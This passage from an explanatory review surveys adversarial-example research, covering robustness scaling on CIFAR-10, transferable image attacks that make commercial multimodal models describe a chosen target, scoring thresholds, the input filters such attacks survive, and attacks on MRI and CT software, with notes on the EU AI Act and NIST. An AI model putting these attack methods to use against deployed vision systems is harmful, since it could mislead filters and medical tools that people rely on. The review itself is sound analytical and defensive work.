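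Bartoldson and colleagues also studied how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. Earlier record-holding models had used more computation than their robustness required. By balancing these factors better, the researchers beat the previous record with 20 percent less computation in training and 70 percent less when classifying images. But in their fitted curves, robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off at about 90 percent, and they consider it impractical to get much beyond 74 percent by scaling alone.

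They then showed people images that had fooled their best network. From this small test, they estimate that human accuracy under the same attacks would also level off near 90 percent, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer seem to match their original labels. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and often blurry, so changing the right pixels by 8 brightness steps can turn an unclear image of a frog into an unclear image of something else.

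A perfect score at this budget would therefore mean agreeing with wrong labels, so the gap that matters is between 74 and about 90 percent. The result is modest for more than a decade's work, since that gap remains even on small pictures with ten labels and one kind of change.

### From labels to descriptions

Most multimodal models have a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers. A smaller part converts these lists into a form that a language model can use alongside the user's question. An attacker only needs to fool the encoder. If a perturbation makes the encoder's output for a dog resemble its output for a bedside lamp, the language model will describe a lamp.

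The makers of commercial models keep their encoders private, so attackers have to develop an attack on models that anyone can download and rely on it transferring to the commercial ones. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack. The attackers paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target photographs. They altered each photograph in the first set until several open encoders produced nearly the same output for it as for its target, both for the whole picture and for its parts. The budget for the changes was 16/255, twice the common limit. They then gave the altered photographs to the commercial models and asked for a description of each in at most 25 words.

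In August 2026, the attack succeeded on 61.4 percent of the pairs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6 percent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 81.2 percent with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. With two other versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, it succeeded on 55.7 and 59.6 percent. These figures count only targeted successes, so when the attack failed, the model may have described the photograph correctly or given a different wrong description.

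Jia and colleagues also tested earlier models from the same companies, and tried two older attacks on both sets of models. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Jia and colleagues' attack | MPCAttack | M-Attack-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6 | 45.3 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2 | 72.4 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 66.9 |
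| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | 67.3 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 71.3 | 55.3 |

The newer GPT and Claude models resisted all three attacks better than their predecessors, and the newer Gemini model resisted all three slightly worse. Each figure is based on 1,000 pairs and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the changes in GPT are clearly real, but those in Gemini may be due to chance. The improvements may not come from deliberate defences, because a different encoder or way of resizing pictures could accidentally make transfer harder. The better attack outweighed the improvement in GPT, as GPT-5.6 Sol did worse against the new attack than GPT-5.5 had done against the two older ones.

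### What counts as success?

A description has no single right answer, so Jia and colleagues judged success by similarity. For each pair, the commercial model described both the altered photograph and the target photograph. Another language model, GPT-4o, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

Unrelated photographs hardly ever pass this test by chance. Two weak attacks in the same study succeeded on fewer than 1 percent of the pairs with the six earlier commercial models, so lenient scoring alone doesn't explain the high figures. But a rating of 0.5 is a low threshold, and the result depends heavily on which threshold is used.

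In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (May 2026), Yuan, Mao and colleagues measured how much. Their attack has the same budget and a similar scoring method. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 pairs that passed at each of four thresholds.

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3 | 46.9 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
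| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning | 92.7 | 74.0 | 59.9 | 15.0 |

The same attack on the same model can thus be reported as having a success rate of 75 percent or 4 percent. Which figure is more informative depends on what the ratings mean. Yuan and colleagues told the judge to give 1.0 only to descriptions that are nearly identical in meaning. They set 0.7 to 0.8 for the same subject and core meaning, 0.5 to 0.7 for the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 0.3 to 0.5 for descriptions that are related but not very similar.

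For most purposes, an attacker needs only the subject of the target photograph to appear in the description. An attacker who wants a filter to take a tank for an ambulance doesn't care whether the description also mentions the right street. A threshold of 0.5 is enough for that aim, and 0.7 leaves some margin. At 0.9, the altered photograph has to produce almost the same description as the target photograph. Even two accurate descriptions of the same unaltered photograph might not always reach 0.9, and their typical rating would be the natural standard of comparison. The range of 3 to 15 percent therefore underestimates how often these models are fooled, but it does show that the attack usually transfers the gist of the target and not the whole scene.

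A cruder test gave similar results. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o pick up to three nouns for the main subjects of each target photograph, then checked whether those nouns appeared in the description of the altered photograph. With Claude Opus 4.6, at least one noun appeared for 92 percent of 100 pairs, most of the nouns for 76 percent, and all of them for 28 percent. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 73, 52 and 20 percent.

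Two teams ran M-Attack-v2 on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got similar results. Yuan and colleagues report success rates of 37.9 percent on GPT-5.4 and 62.9 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Jia and colleagues report 38.3 and 63.0 percent. The match is partly luck, because the set-ups differed in some details, but it makes a large error by either team unlikely.

Extended reasoning made little difference to the success rate, changing it by less than 3 points at the 0.5 threshold for all three models that Yuan and colleagues tested with and without it. They suggest that the perturbation takes effect before reasoning begins. If the encoder has already represented a dog as a lamp, further reasoning doesn't correct the error.

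Neither scoring method tests whether people still see the original object, which the definition of an adversarial example also requires. In earlier experiments, people made few errors on single images altered by 16 brightness steps, so most of these photographs probably qualify. But those alterations were made using other networks, and using several encoders to push an image towards one target might make more of that target visible.

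### Fainter changes and filtered images

The budget affects the success rate as much as the threshold does. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, Yuan and colleagues varied the budget and averaged the results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded on 60 percent of the pairs at 16/255, 28.3 percent at 8/255 and 4 percent at 4/255. So the high success rates required changes that an attentive viewer might notice, at least in smooth areas such as sky.

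The attack also relies on several open encoders. When Yuan and colleagues used one instead of three, the success rate fell from 44.5 to 6 percent on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8 to 23 percent on Claude Opus 4.6. A weakness that three encoders share is probably more likely to exist in a fourth.

A company could try to destroy the perturbation by filtering every picture before it reaches the model. Jia and colleagues tried six filters on the six earlier commercial models, rather than the models from August, with 100 pairs each. The table gives the average success rate of their attack.

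| Filter | Success (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5 |
| JPEG compression | 80.3 |
| Fewer brightness levels (16 per colour) | 77.8 |
| Smoothing that keeps edges (total variation) | 73.7 |
| Learned compression (ComDefend) | 61.8 |
| Median of neighbouring pixels | 60.5 |
| Learned restoration (DISCO) | 58.7 |

Even with the best filter, the attack still worked on more than half the pairs. The success rate without a filter was high because these 100 pairs were easier than the full set, on which the attack averaged 75 percent with the same six models, so the drop each filter caused is more informative than the rate that remained.

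Yuan and colleagues found that a slight blur had a much larger effect, cutting their attack's success rate to 29 percent on Claude Opus 4.6, 22 percent on Gemini 3 Flash and 3 percent on GPT-5.4. JPEG compression hardly affected the attack, and cropping the edges of the picture seemed to help it a little.

Blurring inputs may not be enough to protect commercial models. Neither team designed its perturbations to survive a particular filter, and tests like these misled the inventors of the broken defences. An attacker who expects a blur can include it in the search for a perturbation. A company might still gain something by keeping its filter secret or changing it often, but that would need an adaptive test before anyone could rely on it.

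### Weak attacks and newer models

Open multimodal models allow a more direct attack, since anyone can run backpropagation through their encoders. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four such models this way in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. The encoders hold between 1.6 and 18 percent of each model's parameters. Untargeted attacks with changes of up to about 13 brightness steps succeeded on at least 93 percent of images for every model. A small language model judged success by checking whether the descriptions before and after the attack had the same content. Some apparent successes may be ordinary variation in wording, which a comparison with random noise would reveal.

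Targeted attacks did much worse, succeeding on up to 47 percent of the pairs with Granite-Vision and on no more than 2 percent with Phi-3.5-Vision. Zini and colleagues call Phi highly robust, but that looks premature. Success on Phi stayed at about 2 percent when they quadrupled the budget to 51 brightness steps, and such a flat response is one sign of a search that has got stuck.

Their result for another model, Qwen2.5-VL, supports this suspicion. With direct access to the encoder of its 3-billion-parameter version, they succeeded on 9 percent of the pairs at 13 steps and 21 percent at about 26. Jia and colleagues attacked the 72-billion-parameter version without any access, at 16 steps, and succeeded on 82 percent. Zini and colleagues say the two versions share an encoder. The teams used different photographs and different judges, but an attacker with more access shouldn't do so much worse,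 so low success in one study is weak evidence that a model is robust.

Attacks on commercial models are also still improving. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates of up to 97 percent across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method first covers parts of a picture and records how a model's description changes, which shows where a perturbation is likely to matter most. They reached 97 percent by querying the target model itself. When they queried an open model instead, without first querying the target, the best result was 93 percent. Typical results will be lower than these two maximums. They kept a standard measure of image quality above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of less than about 8 brightness steps per pixel value.

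Although that paper appeared in October 2026, it tested models older than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models that Jia and colleagues tested in August are the most recent in these four studies, and whether models released since then do better has not yet been measured.

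## How far can a classifier's test score be trusted?

Clean accuracy is a classifier's average accuracy on images like those in the test. It doesn't measure how the classifier handles the worst image close to any of them, so a high score doesn't show that it can resist the attacks that still work on the newest models.

### 94.78 percent and zero

The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested has a clean accuracy of 94.78 percent and a robust accuracy of zero at a budget of 8/255. On 10,000 test images, that means 9,478 right answers, but for every one of those images, standard attacks found a change within that budget that made the network wrong.

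The scores don't conflict, because a photograph stops counting towards robust accuracy as soon as the network mislabels a single permitted variation of it.

Such mistakes can be extremely rare. One CIFAR-10 image can have so many permitted variations that their number has 3,780 digits. Suppose the network gets only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them wrong. Someone who tried a billion random variations would almost certainly find no mistake, yet the number of mistakes around that image would still have about 3,680 digits. An attack finds one by following the gradient instead of searching at random.

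The zero is also more reliable than most robust accuracies, because a better attack might lower a reported 74 percent but can't lower a zero. Anyone can also check each altered image by running the network on it.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that robust accuracy is measured under the worst change to each image but averaged over randomly drawn images, while a real attacker may be free to choose the image. This choice helps even an attacker who doesn't alter the images. If a network gets 5.22 percent of ordinary photographs wrong, someone who submits 50 unrelated photographs has a 93 percent chance of finding at least one that it misclassifies.

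### Do attackers bother with small changes?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker with a real goal usually has an easier way to reach it than using adversarial examples. To make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, the attacker can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers have to plan for signs blown down by wind anyway, and for pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs on them. The same reasoning applies to an entrance with both a face-recognition camera and a guard, where a good prosthetic disguise fools both but patterned glasses fool only the camera.

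To find out what attackers do, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

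This evidence has a gap, though, because the 9,000 pages were the ones that left the detector unsure. If an attacker pushed a page's score well past the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files, the detector would confidently accept the page and the experts would never see it. Incident reports have a similar weakness, because they cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove real attackers never compute gradients, and they call for better forensic methods.

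Their argument about the time and money an attack takes is harder to dismiss. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so using fewer queries seems to have taken more human time. Researchers rarely count that time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money. According to the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote, criminals would spend more on building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature than on computing the adversarial example.

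Attackers also face defenses other than the classifier. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries, often without machine learning. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The test score of the model in that layer is therefore a poor guide to how much spam gets through the whole system.

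Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that the adversarial examples researchers study most aren't a significant concern for real deployments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, most of them from a public list called MITRE ATLAS. In some, success wouldn't have served a real attacker's goals, and in others academics had attacked a working product without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point about missing evidence for programs that detect network intrusions, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than a new search.

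Attacks on machine learning systems happen in practice. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of semi-automated fraud in interviews with practitioners, and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concludes from a survey that such attacks are less common than ordinary security incidents. The best-documented cases involving images are the image spam and the re-filmed boxing matches described earlier, and neither required a small perturbation.

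Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sound more alarmed in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. They write that attacks have worked under real-world conditions and that their impact is growing steadily. Their examples include misread stop signs and misidentified people in glasses. Researchers ran the stop-sign and glasses tests described earlier, so those tests show that such attacks are possible, not that criminals use them. On present evidence, the sceptics are right about what most attackers do now. That could change if defenders block the simple methods, or if someone sells a tool that makes the elaborate ones easy.

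### Errors that need no attacker

Another reason to study small perturbations, even if criminals ignore them, is that they can reveal that a classifier relies on patterns nobody meant it to use, and those patterns may change without an attack. The sceptics' evidence partly supports this. Apruzzese and colleagues found that most of the phishing detector's failures came from "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object around a picture sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects, and they accept that testing on held-out data may not reveal such failures.

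It doesn't follow that a network which resists attacks will also cope with noise, blur and bad weather. The connection is closest for random noise. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat near a photograph, at a Euclidean distance d. If the noise on each pixel value has a standard deviation σ, then:

error rate in noise = Φ(−d/σ)

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point, measured in standard deviations from the mean. With d at 0.25 and σ at 0.1, the error rate is Φ(−2.5), or 0.6 percent. Although this rate is low, the nearest error is so close that changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by little more than one brightness step would reach it. A typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away from the photograph, 22 times as far as the nearest error. If training doubles d to 0.5, the error rate in the same noise falls to about 3 in 10 million.

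In this model, if adding noise to a photograph sometimes makes the classifier get it wrong, there must be an adversarial example close to that photograph. Moving the classifier's decision boundary farther from the photograph helps against both noise and attacks. But doing well on noisy images is weak evidence that a classifier can resist attacks, as Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks showed.

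Fog and blur make large changes in particular directions. If fog mixes a scene with 30 percent white, a pixel value of 0.4 becomes 0.58, a change of 46 brightness steps. Blurring a sharp edge between black and white can shift the pixels beside it by more than 100 steps. A guarantee for changes of up to 8 steps covers neither, so only a test on foggy or blurred pictures can show how well a network classifies them. Adversarial training also works poorly on ImageNet-A and on unfamiliar deepfakes, which is another reason to keep the tests separate.

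### A false detail in an MRI scan

Medical imaging is a good test of the argument about unintended patterns, since errors can be serious even when nobody intends them. Two studies from 2026 used attacks to look for weaknesses, but only the one on CT involves classification. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) is about programs that produce images, not labels.

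An MRI scanner measures how strongly wave patterns of different widths and directions are present in a picture, and software works out the picture from these measurements. Measuring everything would take hours, so hospitals take fewer measurements than the picture has pixels and use software to fill in the rest. Neural networks produce better-looking pictures than older methods, but they can add details that aren't in the patient or remove real ones.

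Buğday and colleagues tried to make two such networks, U-Net and E2E-VarNet, draw a short white line in the middle of knee and brain scans. Let z be the scanner's measurements, F the network and y the network's normal picture with the line drawn on it. They looked for a tiny change δ that minimises:

(average squared difference between F(z + δ) and y where the line goes) + (average squared difference between F(z + δ) and F(z) everywhere else)

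The first part is for producing the false line, and the second keeps the rest of the picture unchanged. The search is a version of projected gradient descent with 150 steps.

The attack almost always brought this total close to zero. To check that the change was hard to see, the researchers made basic pictures from the measurements without a network. The pictures from before and after the attack typically differed by about 0.3 percent of the brightness range or less. The networks' pictures differed by roughly 1 to 5 percent on average, depending on the network and the type of scan. The distortion often spread well beyond the line, and in some knee scans the joint changed shape. Buğday and colleagues consider the results realistic enough to mislead an expert, but they did not base this on a test with radiologists.

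They also tried to detect the false details by comparing each network's picture with one made by an older method. Three standard measures of image quality gave almost the same range of values with and without the attack. One likely reason is that such measures average over the whole picture. If 40 pixels out of 100,000 are wrong by half the brightness range, the average squared error is only 0.0001. Most people would take that for a good match, even though a doctor may base a diagnosis on those 40 pixels.

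The study shows that very small changes to real measurements can be harmful. Buğday and colleagues also conclude that noise alone can easily cause hallucinations in practice, but that doesn't follow, because they optimised the perturbations they report, and random noise of the same size could be far less harmful. To find out how often noise causes false details, they would need to add random noise to many scans and count the cases. Earlier studies disagree about whether neural networks are more fragile than the older methods.

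### Faint objects in a CT scan

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a program that classifies images in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*. Hospitals want to use the lowest dose of radiation at which people can still see faint objects in a CT scan. The program predicts how sure a human observer would be that an object is present, from 0 (absent) to 3 (certainly present), and marks where it is. Its training and test images show a plastic block with small cylinders inside, not patients.

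The fast gradient sign method altered the program's classification of up to about 75 percent of images by making changes that the researchers describe as imperceptible. A slower attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, succeeded on 52 percent of images before adversarial training and 7 percent after it.

The drop may exaggerate the improvement. The slower attack has no fixed budget, so it should succeed on nearly every image against an undefended program. It succeeded on only 52 percent, which suggests that its search often got stuck, and it may have got stuck more often after the training. After the training, the fast gradient sign method still succeeded on about 60 percent of images at a larger budget of about 25 brightness steps, but it hardly ever succeeded at budgets below about 2.5 steps.

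Adversarial training did not significantly change how well the program found the objects in unaltered images, and both versions performed much like human observers. A hospital that compared the two versions on an ordinary test would have had no reason to prefer the more robust one.

Balli and colleagues also compared 93 statistics of the images before and after the attacks. Overall brightness hardly changed, but when an attack on the classification succeeded, a measure of fine texture called cluster shade shifted by 20 to 35 percent on average. This suggests the program relies on texture people don't notice. If so, a new scanner that produces slightly different texture might also change its answers, but the researchers didn't test that.

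### Different failures need different remedies

A worst-case test is the natural check for adversarial examples, but its result is only as reliable as the attacks it uses. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones under different settings and with different amounts of computation, which makes the evaluations too optimistic. They built a common test that compares all attacks under the same conditions.

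To deal with nonsense images, a classifier needs an option to abstain, which only works if somebody handles the cases it declines. The phishing detector does roughly this by passing uncertain pages to experts, about 290 a day in July 2022.

With a deepfake, the missing information is where the picture came from. A camera or editing program can supply this by attaching a signed record to the file, so that others can check whether the file has changed. The table shows how these remedies apply to the three images made to fool people or the company's face recogniser.

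| Image | More robust classifier | Option to abstain | Signed record of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of Anna, altered to get the label "Ben" | can restore "Anna" if the change is within the tested budget | helps only if confidence in "Ben" is low | can reveal an edit, but doesn't supply the right label |
| Static labelled "Anna" | may still be confident | the right response, if the classifier can tell that the image is unfamiliar | can show where the file came from, but the recogniser still has no right label to give |
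| Anna's face swapped into Carla's lunch photograph | still answers "Anna", correctly | has no reason to abstain | can show that the picture isn't an unedited photograph |

A classifier that is robust to small changes in real photographs doesn't necessarily abstain when shown static, which is far from any real photograph. Even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested classified some noise-like images with more than 90 percent confidence. A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low still needs robustness, because classifiers are often highly confident in their wrong answers to adversarial examples.

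A record of origin can expose a perturbation that someone added to a file, but not a sticker on a road sign. The camera's signature on a photograph of the altered road sign would be valid, and a classifier could still misread the photograph. The MRI scan with the false line would also pass if the record covered only the scanner and the software, because the picture did come from both. A missing record is weak evidence of tampering, since many genuine pictures have none.

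### What the EU and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their working life. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that occur without an attacker. Where appropriate, they must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, explicitly including adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum score, so neither high clean accuracy nor any particular robust accuracy would show on its own that a provider has complied.

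These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. For systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law, the law firm Garrigues gives the date as 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so a high-risk scanner program sold as part of a medical device would have the later date. The duty to disclose deepfakes already applies.

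The NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2, is voluntary, so it has no date of application. Vassilev and colleagues ask organisations to describe an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Adversarial examples come under "evasion", a type of attack on the integrity of a model's output. The taxonomy also describes defences and their limits, but it doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. It leaves out flaws that cause errors without an attack, such as inaccuracy, so an organisation that relied on it alone would consider stop signs misread because of an attacker's sticker but not those misread because of fog.
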